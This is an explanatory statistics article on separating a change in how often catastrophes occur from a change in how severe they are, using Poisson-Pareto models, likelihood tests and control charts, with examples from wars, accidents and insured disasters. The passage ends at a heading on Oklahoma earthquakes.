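# Telling a change in how often catastrophes happen from a change in how severe they are

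## Event rate and severity distribution: the two parts of a catastrophe record

A catastrophe record is a list of harmful events, such as earthquakes, wars, reactor accidents or terrorist attacks, with a date and a size for each. The event rate is the expected number of events per year above a stated minimum size. Severity is the size of one event, measured in deaths, money, data records lost or physical magnitude. Because severity varies from event to event, it has a distribution. Either the event rate or the severity distribution can change while the other stays the same. The distinction matters most for very large events, which do much of the damage in many catastrophe records but barely affect the yearly count.

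Suppose two countries each keep a list of industrial accidents that killed at least 10 people, and each list has 100 accidents over twenty years. One list has a thin tail, with about one accident in 100 killing 100 people or more. The other has a heavier tail, with about three in 100 that deadly. Plots of accidents per year look much the same for both countries. The medians are also close, at about 14 deaths in the thin-tailed list and 16 in the heavy-tailed one. The worst accident in twenty years differs more, typically killing about 120 people in the thin-tailed country and about 275 in the heavy-tailed one. The counts don't show the risk of accidents larger than either country has yet had. If the patterns hold, an accident that kills 1,000 people should happen about once in 2,000 years in the thin-tailed country and once in 200 years in the heavy-tailed one.

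### The model

Both lists come from a marked point process, a model in which events occur at random times and each carries a "mark", here its severity. The simplest version counts only events of at least a minimum size u, called the threshold (10 deaths in the example). These events arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ, so the expected number in T years is λT, and the numbers in separate periods are independent. The actual number has a standard deviation of √(λT), so a country that expects 100 accidents in twenty years will usually get between 80 and 120. Severities are independent of one another and of the arrival times. The chance that a severity exceeds x, for any x above u, is (x/u)^(−α). This is the Pareto distribution, or power law, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Both countries have λ = 5, but α is 2 in the thin-tailed country and 1.5 in the heavy-tailed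 one.

The exceedance rate, the expected number of events per year larger than x, follows in one step. Go through the events and keep only those larger than x. Each event survives with the same probability, independently of the others, and a Poisson process thinned in this way is still a Poisson process, with its rate multiplied by the probability of survival. Hence:

exceedance rate at x = λ × (x/u)^(−α)

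*Aggregate Loss Models*, Shi and Gao's chapter in an open actuarial textbook, derives the general form of this result for insurance deductibles. If losses arrive at Poisson rate λ and the insurer pays only on losses above a deductible d, payments arrive at a Poisson rate equal to λ times the chance that a loss exceeds d.

The formula separates the two kinds of change. The table shows the thin-tailed country first as it is, then with its event rate doubled, then with the original rate but α lowered from 2 to 1.5.

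| Deaths | Events per year above this size: λ = 5, α = 2 | Rate doubled: λ = 10, α = 2 | Heavier tail: λ = 5, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 |

Doubling λ doubles the exceedance rate in every row. Lowering α multiplies the rates by 1, 3.2, 10 and 32, because the multiplier is (x/u)^0.5, which grows without limit as x increases. The two changes have the same effect at 40 deaths. Doubling λ raises the exceedance rate more below that size, and lowering α raises it more above it.

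In a record of ordinary length, chance can hide the difference between the two countries. Among 100 accidents, the thin-tailed country should have one that kills at least 100 people, and the heavy-tailed country about three. But the thin-tailed country will have three or more about one time in twelve, and the heavy-tailed country will have one or none about one time in six. This is why tests for a change in the tail need far more events than tests for a change in the count.

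Actuaries and researchers who study war both use this model. Actuaries call their version the collective risk model, in which a year's total loss is the sum of a random number of claims, each of random size. Because they assume that the number and size of claims are independent, they can fit one model to the claim counts and another to the claim amounts.

In the study of war, the model goes back to the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, Richardson (1944) used Quincy Wright's list of wars to count the outbreaks in each year from 1500 to 1931. There were 299 in 432 years, or about 0.69 a year. A Poisson process with that rate would be expected to produce 216 years with no new war, 150 with one and 52 with two. The actual numbers were 223, 142 and 48, and chance alone would produce a misfit of that size about three times in ten. But in blocks of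 54 years, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 to 54, which is too uneven for a constant rate, although the totals for the two halves of the period, 143 and 156, showed no sign of a steady drift. Yearly counts can therefore fit a constant λ even when the rate varies over generations.

In 1948 Richardson supplied the other half of the model, the severity distribution. He plotted the frequency of deadly quarrels, from homicides to world wars, against their size on logarithmic scales and got a roughly straight falling line, which is characteristic of a power law (González-Val, 2015, *War size distribution*). A power-law tail can put most of the harm into very few events. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), the two world wars account for about 60 percent of the deaths in Richardson's catalogue, which covers some 130 years and includes murders. Dombry,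 Tillier and Wintenberger proved that when independent marks have heavy tails, an extreme outcome typically comes from one very large event rather than several moderately large ones (2021, *Hidden regular variation for point processes and the single/multiple large point heuristic*).

### Rate, scale and shape changes

In a rate change, λ changes and the severity distribution stays the same. A shape change alters the proportions of small, large and very large events, as happens when α falls. It can also affect only part of the distribution. For example, a new mechanism could make the few worst accidents ten times deadlier while ordinary accidents kept their old pattern, and an estimate of α from 100 mostly small events would then barely change.

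A scale change makes every event larger or smaller by the same factor, and it is easy to mistake for a rate change. If every factory in the thin-tailed country doubled its workforce, and every accident then killed twice as many people as it would have before, the total number of accidents would stay the same. But more accidents would have at least 10 deaths, because those that would have killed between 5 and 9 people would now kill between 10 and 18. The new count above 10 would equal the old count above 5, which is 5 × (5/10)^(−2) = 20 a year by the formula. In general, doubling every loss multiplies the count above a fixed threshold by 2^α (4 when α is 2, about 2.8 when α is 1.5), as long as the power law holds down to half the threshold.

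The severities on the list still follow a Pareto distribution from 10 deaths upward with α = 2, and their median is still 14. An analyst who has only this list will report that accidents have become four times as frequent and no deadlier, while one who has a list of all accidents, however small, will report a steady frequency and a doubling of severity. Both are right about their own lists, so "stable frequency" is meaningful only with a stated threshold.

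An exam question from Shi and Gao shows the same effect without a power law. An insurer expects 300 losses a year on a dental plan, each equally likely to be 40, 80, 120 or 200. Severity then rises by 50 percent with no change in frequency, and the insurer imposes a deductible of 100. Three quarters of the losses now exceed the deductible, so the insurer expects 225 payments a year. Without the rise in severity, only half would exceed it, and the insurer would expect 150 payments.

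Inflation is a scale change of this kind for any record kept in money. The US weather agency NOAA adjusts for it in its list of billion-dollar disasters by converting older costs to current prices. Its annual review, *2024* (2025), counts 403 disasters, including 57 that cost less than $1 billion at the time and reach the threshold only after the adjustment. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objects that the list is still uneven. In *billion dollar disasters on steroids*, a post on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he counts 91 disasters that NOAA has added since 2020 and argues that 55 of them would not have met a $1 billion threshold in the 1980s or 1990s. He estimates that the upward trend would shrink by about half if the threshold itself rose with prices.

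Blair Fix's hostile reply, *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Economics from the Top Down, 2025), makes a different complaint about the same threshold, which is that it makes the average disaster appear to shrink relative to GDP. Fix is right on this narrow point, as the Pareto formula shows. When α is greater than 1, the average size of events above a threshold u is αu/(α − 1), so the average moves in proportion to the threshold. One billion dollars is a smaller share of a growing economy every year, so the average cost of a listed disaster will fall as a share of GDP even if the distribution of disasters relative to GDP stays the same.

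Real severities seldom follow an exact power law all the way down to a convenient threshold, so analysts often fit a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that an event above the threshold u exceeds it by more than y as (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, when ξ is zero the tail is exponential, and when β = ξu the formula reduces to the plain Pareto. Analysts choose this curve because a theorem of extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to it. Fitting it to everything above a high threshold is called the peaks over threshold method. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (Leppisaari, 2013) applies this method to a century of accidents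 in Finland and Sweden that killed more than three people. The simple version keeps λ, β and ξ constant, and Leppisaari notes that the most direct way to describe a changing record is to let the parameters depend on time. Having separate scale and shape parameters also helps analysts detect a scale change, which looks like a pure rate change only when the tail is an exact power law. With an exponential tail, doubling every loss doubles the average excess over the threshold, so the change is visible in the event sizes.

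The generalized Pareto has infinite variance when ξ is above 1/2 (α below 2) and an infinite mean when ξ is above 1 (α below 1). When the mean is infinite, the average severity never settles as the record grows, so a rise or fall in it over a few decades is weak evidence that the severity distribution has changed.

### Missing events and changing exposure

Compilers miss small events more often than large ones, and many lists exclude small events by rule. Chernobai, Burnecki and colleagues studied how these omissions affect estimates in *Modelling catastrophe claims with left-truncated severity distributions*, using US insured losses from natural catastrophes. Property Claim Services, which supplied the data, listed an event only when it expected claims of at least $5 million, and raised this threshold to $25 million in 1997. If F is the probability that a loss falls below the threshold,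 the observed event rate is (1 − F) times the true rate.

An incomplete record also distorts the severity estimate. Chernobai and colleagues fitted curves to the losses above $25 million from 1990 to 1996 twice, once as though the list were complete and once allowing for the missing smaller losses. The correction raised ξ for the generalized Pareto from 0.53 to 0.81, which lowers α from about 1.9 to 1.2 and makes the tail much heavier. But the estimated share of missing losses varied widely with the choice of curve. It was 4 percent under the Burr distribution, 33 percent under the generalized Pareto, 43 percent under the lognormal, 82 percent under the Weibull and nearly 100 percent under the gamma. An estimate of the full event rate therefore depends heavily on a guess about the sizes of unrecorded losses. It is safer to set u where recording is complete and make no claim about anything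 smaller.

Improvements in recording can also mislead. Suppose the thin-tailed country at first lists only half of the accidents that kill between 10 and 20 people, and later lists them all. Three quarters of its accidents fall in that band. The list grows from about 3.1 accidents a year to 5, and the share that kill 100 people or more drops from 1.6 percent to 1 percent. A reader would conclude that accidents had become more frequent and milder, even though the exceedance rate at 100 deaths was 0.05 a year throughout.

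The compiler must also decide what counts as one event. Wright's list gave four of the largest wars both as wholes and in parts. Richardson mostly kept the parts, to make the wars less unequal in size, so he counted the First World War as five wars. Splitting one event into five raises the event rate and thins the tail of the severity distribution, even though the history is the same.

Other things being equal, the event rate is proportional to exposure, the amount of activity that could produce events. If each insurance policy produces claims at Poisson rate λ, then n policies produce them at rate nλ. Similarly, twice as many reactors of the same safety should have twice as many accidents a year but the same number per year of reactor operation. The rate per unit of exposure is therefore useful for judging whether the activity has become safer, and the rate per calendar year for estimating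 how many accidents to expect.

Dividing by exposure brings in an assumption, however. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives two examples. The number of pairs of nations that could fight grows with the square of the number of nations, so wars per pair will appear to decline as the number of nations grows, even if wars arrive at a constant rate. Dividing battle deaths by world population also nearly always produces a decline, and it assumes that each extra person anywhere adds equally to the violence of every war. Clauset finds little evidence for that assumption. In the terms used above, dividing by a growing population adds a scale change to the data.

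### Two ways to quote the exponent

Papers on power laws use one of two exponents to describe the same tail. The tail exponent α describes the chance of exceeding x, which falls as x^(−α). Many papers instead give the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely sizes close to x are. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) by Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, a standard reference for fitting such curves, uses the density exponent. The density exponent is α + 1, because the chance of exceeding x is the integral of the density from x upward, and integrating x^(−(α+1)) gives a result proportional to x^(−α).

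For interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset reports a density exponent of 1.53, which is a tail exponent of 0.53. González-Val reports a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail exponent of 0.74, for a wider set of wars that includes civil and colonial ones. The two kinds of exponent are easy to confuse in his paper because he uses the letter a for both the density exponent and the slope of a plot of rank against size, which is a tail exponent. The values below 1 that he gets from the plot are compatible with his density exponent of 1.74 once it is converted to a tail exponent.

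The same scheme works for logarithmic scales such as Richardson's magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. If deaths follow a power law, magnitudes follow an exponential distribution, and each extra unit of magnitude divides the exceedance rate by 10^α.

The exponent conversion is worth checking every time, because an error of 1 changes the probabilities little near the threshold but greatly in the tail. With the correct tail exponent of 0.53, a war that has passed 7,061 battle deaths has about a 9 percent chance of passing 706,100. Using 1.53 instead gives about 0.09 percent, which is too low by a factor of 100.

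## Tests that separate a rate change from a shape change

An analyst who splits a catastrophe record at some date wants to know whether the frequency of events changed then, and whether the distribution of their sizes did. In the Poisson and Pareto model, each question has its own estimate and test.

### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed record, read as a function of the unknown parameters. Suppose n events occurred in T years, with severities x₁ to xₙ, all at least u. A Poisson process with rate λ produces events at exactly those dates with probability density λⁿe^(−λT). Each severity then contributes its Pareto density, αu^α/xᵢ^(α+1). The likelihood is the product:

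L(λ, α) = [λⁿe^(−λT)] × [product over events of αu^α/xᵢ^(α+1)]

The first bracket contains only λ and the second only α. Write yᵢ = log(xᵢ/u) for the log-severity of an event, using natural logarithms. Then, apart from a term without parameters,

log L = (n log λ − λT) + (n log α − α Σyᵢ)

The first part is largest at λ = n/T, the observed number of events per year. The second is largest at α = n/Σyᵢ, which is one divided by the mean log-severity. That mean is called the Hill estimator. The standard errors of log λ and log α are both about 1/√n, so with 100 events each parameter has a standard error of about 10 percent.

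To compare two periods, the analyst fits the model once with common parameters and once with separate parameters for each period. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the separate fit. Because the log-likelihood is a sum, so is the statistic:

G = G(λ) + G(α)

G(λ) = 2[n₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) + n₂ log(λ₂/λ₀)]

G(α) = 2[n₁ log(α₁/α₀) + n₂ log(α₂/α₀)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the estimates for the two periods, and 0 marks the estimate from both periods combined. If nothing changed, G(λ) and G(α) each exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and their sum exceeds 5.99 about as often.

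Suppose the two lists of 100 accidents from the example above came from one country in successive twenty-year periods, and the estimates of α equaled the true values, 2 and then 1.5. The counts are equal, so G(λ) is zero. G(α) is 4.12, just enough to reject a constant α at the 5 percent level. The joint test does not reject, because its statistic is also 4.12 and its critical value is 5.99. An analyst who already suspects a change in severity should therefore test α alone.

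A rejection based on G(λ) doesn't prove that events became more frequent, because under an exact power law a scale change also affects only the λ part.

### Tests for two periods

A binomial test is enough to compare the counts. If the rate stayed the same, then, given the total number of events, each one falls in the second period with probability T₂/(T₁ + T₂), whatever λ is. Suppose two equal periods have 13 and 33 events. With an unchanged rate, 46 events would split at least that unevenly in only about one in 200 records. The same test works with exposure in place of years. If exposure was twice as large in the second period, each event would fall there with probability 2/3. The expected split would then be about 15 and 31, so 13 and 33 would be consistent with an unchanged rate per unit of exposure.

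The most direct test of severities compares the mean log-severities of the two periods. When severity follows a Pareto distribution, log-severity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If α is unchanged, the ratio of the two means has an F distribution with 2n₂ and 2n₁ degrees of freedom. This F test is exact even in small samples, and a change in λ doesn't affect it. But it assumes a power law, and if the tail departs from it, a scale change can shift the mean log-severity. The test may then reject even though the far tail's exponent hasn't changed.

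The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test makes no assumption about the form of the distribution. It measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of severity in the two periods, and rejects the hypothesis that they are the same if the gap is too wide to be chance. It can therefore detect changes that leave the mean log-severity the same, but it has less power against a change in α. It is also weak in the upper tail, where both cumulative distributions are close to 1 and can't be far apart.

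The analyst can also fix a second, higher threshold and compare the share of events that pass it before and after the suspected change. A change in λ alone does not affect the expected share, because it scales the numbers of large and small events by the same factor. This test needs no assumption about the tail beyond the higher threshold, but it ignores how far above or below that threshold each event falls.

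Comparing the largest event in each period does not test for a change in shape, because the largest event tends to grow with the number of events even when α is constant.

### Thirteen events or 470

Events at least 10,000 times the threshold size can become 2.5 times as frequent if either the event rate λ rises 2.5-fold or the tail exponent α falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The drop in α has this effect because 10,000^0.1 is about 2.5. These exponents are close to the 0.53 that Clauset reports for interstate wars. With two periods of equal length and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, an analyst has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (80 percent power) if the true difference is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), by the usual normal approximation.

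If a higher rate caused the rise, the difference in log λ is log 2.5 = 0.916. The variance of the estimated difference is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Since n₂ is 2.5 times n₁, this equals 1.4/n₁. Setting 0.916 equal to 2.80 × √(1.4/n₁) gives about 13 events before the change and 33 after.

If the tail caused the change, log α differs between the two periods by log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182. With n events in each period, the estimate of that difference has variance 2/n. Setting 0.182 equal to 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × √(2/n), gives an n of about 470.

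The estimates of log λ and log α from n events have the same standard error. The logarithm of the exceedance rate is log λ − α log(x/u), so a small change in log λ moves it by the same amount, while a small change in log α moves it by α log(x/u) times as much. That factor is about 5 at 10,000 times the threshold when α is near 0.55. To produce the same rise in the far tail, log α therefore needs to change only a fifth as much as log λ. The number of events needed to detect a change is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting the shape change takes about 25 times as many events.

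The gap depends on how far above the threshold the losses are. At 10 times the threshold, the fall in α raises the exceedance rate by only 26 percent. Detecting a 26 percent rise in λ would take about 270 events before the change in rate and 330 after it, which is not much easier than detecting the change in α.

The 470 assumes the F test. Other tests of the same fall in α need more events:

| Test of severities, α falling from 0.6 to 0.5 | Events needed in each period |
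| --- | --- |
| F test on mean log-severities | 470 |
| Share above the size that about a fifth of events pass | 730 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | at most 1,400 |
| Share above 10,000 times the threshold | 3,300 |

The last row applies the 13-against-33 problem to giant events. To have 13 of them before and 33 after, the record must hold about 3,300 events in each period. The record that was enough to detect the rate change, with 13 events before and 33 after, should contain on average 0.05 giant events before and 0.13 after. Any conclusion about giant events drawn from that record depends entirely on the assumption that the distribution of severities did not change.

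### Which events bear on the shape

In an exact Pareto distribution, every event above u bears on the shape, although it is often claimed that only the largest do. Each one enters Σyᵢ, so an accident that killed 12 people is evidence for a thin tail just as one that killed 500 is evidence for a heavy one. If the compiler recorded only that the largest tenth of events passed some high mark, and not their sizes, the information about α would fall by exactly a tenth. If the compiler kept only those events, with their sizes, and discarded the rest, it would fall by nine tenths.

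The claim is right when only the tail changes. Suppose α falls from 0.6 to 0.5 above a size that one event in ten exceeds, and the distribution of smaller events stays the same. Only the events above that size carry information about the change, so the analyst needs 470 of them in each period, or 4,700 events of all sizes per period. Applying the F test to the whole list would require roughly 40,000 events in each period, because the mean log-severity would rise by only 2 percent.

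A change confined to the very worst accidents is even harder to detect. If the worst accident in the thin-tailed country's list had killed 1,200 people instead of 120, the estimate of α would fall from 2 to about 1.9, a change smaller than its standard error of 0.2.

Whether to use the whole record or only its tail therefore depends on where the change is expected. Solow (1999), in *On Testing for Change in Extreme Events*, compared the two approaches for climate series and found that using only the tail has clear advantages but can lose a substantial amount of information.

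### Extremes that become more frequent with a constant tail exponent

Records often change gradually, and an analyst may trust the power law only for the extremes. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou developed a method for such records in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*. "Heteroscedastic" here means that the distribution of the extremes varies over time. If X₁ to Xₙ are the observations in time order, then for very large x, the chance that Xᵢ exceeds x is c(i/n) times the chance under one common distribution, where c averages 1 over the record. Extremes can thus be more frequent in some periods than in others, but the tail exponent stays the same. The statistical papers write the shape ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution as γ, the extreme value index, so γ = 1/α.

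To test whether extremes have become more or less frequent, the analyst takes the k largest observations in the whole record and notes when they occurred. If the frequency is constant, about a quarter of them should fall in the first quarter of the record, half in the first half, and so on. The test statistic is the largest gap between the actual and expected shares at any point in the record, multiplied by √k. The analyst rejects a constant frequency at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds about 1.36. With k = 100, finding 64 of the largest observations in the second half is enough to reject it.

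Applying the Hill estimator to the same k observations, regardless of date, gives an estimate of γ. Einmahl and colleagues prove that the estimates of the frequency pattern and of γ are independent in large samples, which matches the split of the Pareto likelihood.

The method also tests its assumption that γ is constant. One version of the test, from a talk by Zhou (2016), divides the record into blocks that each contain the same number of extremes, estimates γ in each block, and adds up the squared relative deviations from the overall estimate. Because the blocks contain equal numbers of extremes rather than years, a change in frequency doesn't distort the comparison. An earlier test by Quintos, Fan and Phillips has identically distributed observations as its null hypothesis, so it can reject when only the scale has changed.

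In their talk under this title, Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2013) reported simulations of 100 records with 5,000 observations each. Zhou's simulations used 1,000 records of the same length and two tests of constant frequency, one based on the largest gap and the other on the average squared gap.

| What changed in the simulated record | Hypothesis tested | Rejections at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
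| Nothing | Constant γ | 4 of 100 |
| Scale rose ninefold | Constant γ | 3 of 100 |
| Scale rose ninefold | Constant scale | 100 of 100 |
| γ rose from 0.7 to 1.3 (α fell from 1.4 to 0.8) | Constant γ | 50 of 100 |
| Nothing | Constant frequency | 44 and 47 of 1,000 |
| Frequency of extremes rose threefold | Constant frequency | 998 and 999 of 1,000 |
| Frequency rose threefold, then fell back | Constant frequency | 838 and 921 of 1,000 |
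| Brief spike in the middle of the record | Constant frequency | 930 and 903 of 1,000 |

The test of constant γ correctly ignored a large scale change, but it missed half of the records in which the tail became much heavier. This miss rate is close to what the two-period arithmetic predicts. The number of extremes limits the test's power, and 5,000 observations contain few. When Einmahl and colleagues applied the method to stock returns, they used the 130 largest values from samples of about this length, or about 65 in each half. With 65 extremes in each half and γ averaging 0.85 and then 1.15, the F test would have a power of about 40 percent.

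*Trend detection for heteroscedastic extremes* proposes a parametric test designed for a frequency that only rises or only falls. In a short simulation study, this test could be more powerful than the largest-gap test, even when the assumed form of the trend was wrong.

To apply the method to a catastrophe list, the analyst must decide what counts as an observation. If the observations are calendar days, most of them with no loss, c tracks how often large events occur per day, which depends on both the event rate and the severity distribution. If the observations are the events themselves, in order, c tracks the share of events that are large and does not depend on the event rate. Neither version separates a change in the frequency of extremes from a change in scale, because the two look alike in a power-law tail.

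The constant-γ assumption is hard to check in practice, and the result for the S&P 500 share index depends heavily on the test. For daily returns from 1988 to 2007, Zhou found no sign of a change in γ (p-values of 0.98 and 0.76), although the frequency of extremes clearly varied. When he extended the sample to 2012, which added the financial crisis, both tests strongly rejected a constant γ. De Haan and Zhou (2020), in *Trends in Extreme Value Indices*, applied a newer test to losses on the index from 1988 to 2012 and did not reject a constant γ. They did reject it for 1963 to 2012, whereas the 2013 talk gave a p-value of 0.11 for 1968 to 2012.

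The tests may disagree partly because they have different starting hypotheses. De Haan and Zhou designed theirs to allow constant-γ records that the older tests exclude. It estimates γ in many short windows, each with its own threshold, and checks whether the running total of these estimates rises in a straight line. In their simulations, raising the number of extremes k from 100 to 200 gave much higher power against every trend they tried. But with k = 200 and their narrower window, each local estimate uses 10 extremes out of 250 observations.

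The test in *Time-Varying Tails (2026)* measures how far the estimated path of γ departs from its average, giving more weight to the more precise parts. The paper points out that a single threshold for the whole record falls at different depths in the tail at different dates. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes (2026)* assumes a constant tail index and checks the assumption on its own data. The two halves of the record gave similar estimates, but four periods gave values from 0.6 to 0.9. The paper treats these as close because the same number of moments would be finite. That standard is lenient, because a gap that size changes the exceedance rate at 100 times the threshold by a factor of about four or more.

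### Clustered events

The critical values above assume independent observations, but extremes often come in clusters. If large events always arrived in groups of four, the count in any period would have four times the variance of a Poisson count, and gaps due to chance would be twice as wide. A largest-gap test with the usual critical value of 1.36 would then falsely detect a change in frequency in about three out of four records in which nothing had changed.

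Bücher and Jennessen (2022), in *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes*, extend the method to dependent data. They show that the estimates still centre on the right values but their variance changes, so the standard critical values fail. One replacement they offer is a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the observations many times to estimate how wide a gap can arise by chance in data with this much dependence. The other divides the statistic by a measure of variability computed from the same data, which is much faster but slightly less powerful. They also estimate the extremal index, whose reciprocal can be read as the average cluster size.

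When two series are observed together, such as losses in two neighbouring countries, the standard critical values for comparing their frequency patterns fail if the link between the series' extremes changes over time. Hu and Hou (2025), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula*, therefore use the bootstrap to test whether the series have the same γ and the same frequency pattern.

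### When the date of the change is unknown

An analyst who picks the most striking break in the record and tests it as though its date had been fixed in advance will find changes too often. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test allows for the search. For severities, the analyst adds up the log-severities in order of occurrence, subtracts the straight line that a constant mean would produce, and takes the largest deviation from it. Dividing this deviation by √n times the mean log-severity gives a statistic with the same 5 percent critical value as before, 1.36. For a date fixed in advance at the middle of the record, the critical value would be 0.98. Because the CUSUM critical value is higher, the test needs more events. In the example in which α falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the number needed in each half rises from 470 to at most about 760.

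Kim and Lee (2009) developed two versions of this kind of test in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*. The first counts the observations above a high threshold over time, and the second adds up their log-excesses over that threshold. In simulations with independent data and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the count version rejected the hypothesis of no change between 2.4 and 5.6 percent of the time and was more stable than the log-excess version. For a single abrupt change to a heavier tail, the date of the largest deviation converges on the true date of the change as the record grows.

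Despite the title, neither version isolates a change in the tail exponent. The count version responds to any change in how often observations pass the threshold. The size version adds up log-excesses over calendar time, so more exceedances of the same typical size also change it. Kim and Lee's theorem requires only that the high quantiles rise by some factor greater than 1, and a pure scale change meets that condition. To isolate α, the test should sum log-excesses over successive events above a fixed threshold, as described above, and not over time.

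Conversely, Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, object that tests based on the tail index miss changes of location and scale, because these leave the index the same. That is true of the index, but Kim and Lee's statistics do respond to such changes. They also object that the results depend heavily on how much of the sample counts as the tail, for which recommendations in the literature range from the top 20 percent to the top 5 percent.

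Fan and colleagues propose testing expected shortfall instead, which is the average loss among, say, the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Expected shortfall changes with scale as well as shape, so the test can't tell the two apart. The theory behind the test also requires somewhat more than a finite variance, which for a power law means α above 2. It therefore doesn't cover wars, or even the thin-tailed country, where α is exactly 2.

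Dierckx (2011), in *Trends and change points in the tail behaviour*, bases the tests on the Pareto likelihood. She lets γ change linearly with time and raises the threshold over time, so that the same small share of events counts as extreme at every date. The example is a list of 62 major disasters from 1970 to the start of 2009, compiled by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with losses adjusted for inflation. Using 31 extremes, Dierckx estimates γ = 0.001 + 0.137x, where x is the number of five-year periods since 1970, and finds the slope significantly different from zero. Taken literally, the tail had almost no spread in 1970, and by 2009 γ was about 1.07, so the mean loss was infinite. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 31 events on a list of only the biggest disasters. Dierckx also describes a likelihood-ratio test that checks every possible split of the record for a sudden change in the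 trend.

In *Multiple Change-Point Detection for Poisson Processes*, Dion-Blanc, Hawat and colleagues (2023) look for several changes in the event rate at once, assuming a constant rate between changes. Between two consecutive events, a change point fits best at one end of the gap. The best change points therefore always lie at an event or just before one, leaving only 2n candidate dates for n events. Maximum likelihood alone fails because a segment of almost no length around a single event has an almost infinite estimated rate, so they add a term that penalises such segments. To choose the number of changes, they randomly divide the events in two. The thinning property of Poisson processes makes the two parts independent, with the same change points, so the analyst can fit one and check the fit on the other. They extend the method to marked Poisson processes.

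A temporary change may be too small for any method to detect. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes*, Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025) study events whose rate jumps from a baseline B by an amount A and then falls back. They prove that when A is much smaller than √B, no method can do much better than a coin toss at telling whether a jump occurred, because the count varies by about √B even without one. When A is much larger than √B, a jump can be detected even if the baseline is unknown. The result is for large rates, so it is only a rough guide for small ones. In the example country, with five accidents a year, √5 is 2.2, so a burst that adds one accident a year and fades within a year or so would be undetectable. A lasting change of the same size would eventually be detectable, because evidence for it accumulates.

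### When severities depend on the timing of events

The likelihood splits into separate rate and severity factors only if the severity distribution doesn't depend on λ or the event dates. If it does, the size of the error from treating the two separately depends on the kind of dependence.

In some records, one event makes others more likely for a while, as when an earthquake triggers aftershocks. If the size of each event is still independent of what came before, the severity factor of the likelihood is unchanged and the F test remains valid. The binomial test on counts is not valid, because clustering makes the counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. For one class of such records, Dion-Blanc and colleagues rescale time so that the events follow a Poisson process, then look for changes in the rate.

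The problem is worse when severity depends on the wait since the last event. Suppose strain builds up steadily and each event releases whatever has accumulated. If events come twice as often, they will be half as large on average. A test of severities will reject a constant distribution even though only the frequency changed. Both tests are then detecting the same change, so an analyst who treats their results as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence.

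A changing mix of events can produce the same confusion without any such mechanism. Suppose ordinary accidents occur four times a year with α = 2, chemical accidents occur once a year with α = 1.5, and chemical accidents then triple. The total rises from five to seven a year, and the share of accidents that kill at least 100 people rises from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Both the rate and the shape change in the pooled record, although neither kind of accident has become deadlier. Testing each kind separately avoids this confusion but leaves smaller samples.

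An analyst can check whether severity depends on timing by correlating log-severity with the time since the previous event, or with the number of events in the previous year. Shuffling the severities among the dates a few thousand times shows how large a correlation could arise by chance. With only 50 events, this check will often miss moderate dependence.

### Monitoring a record as it grows

The tests above are applied to a finished record. A regulator who wants to notice a change as it happens can use a control chart, a running statistic that triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit. Quality engineers use charts that track both the time between events and their size.

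A simple test based on the likelihood uses two running totals. Let λ₀ and α₀ be the normal rate and exponent. After each event, the analyst records the wait w since the previous event and the log-severity y. To detect a rise in the rate by a factor r, the analyst adds log r − (r − 1)λ₀w to the first total. To detect a fall in the exponent to α₁, the analyst adds log(α₁/α₀) + (α₀ − α₁)y to the second. The analyst resets a total to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when it passes a limit h.

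Because the likelihood factorises into a rate part and a severity part, adding the two increments gives a valid joint chart. This chart responds sooner when both parts worsen together, but its alarm doesn't identify which part changed, so the separate totals are worth keeping too. Some simpler charts plot severity divided by waiting time. They can miss a change in which events become rarer and proportionally larger, because the two effects cancel.

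With the alarm threshold h set at 6.9, false alarms occur on average no more than once in 1,000 events. The expected delay in detecting a change is roughly h divided by the average amount that each event adds to the running total after the change. After a 2.5-fold rise in the rate, each event adds 0.32 on average, so the alarm comes after about 22 events. After a fall in the shape parameter α from 0.6 to 0.5, each event adds 0.018 on average, so the alarm takes about 390 events. In a record that starts with five events a year, the alarm would come in less than two years for the rate change and in about 78 years for the shape change.

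These figures assume that the analyst knows the normal values exactly. Brandenberger and colleagues criticise CUSUM methods because the classical version assumes full knowledge of the process before and after the change. With a baseline of 100 events, the standard error of α₀ is 10 percent. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is only 17 percent, so much of the apparent movement could come from error in the baseline estimate.

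A chart that updates only when an event occurs is slow to show a falling rate, because it receives no data during a long quiet spell. To detect the fall sooner, the analyst has to include the current, unfinished wait. If reports arrive late, that wait will look longer than it is.

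## Earthquakes in Oklahoma after wastewater injection

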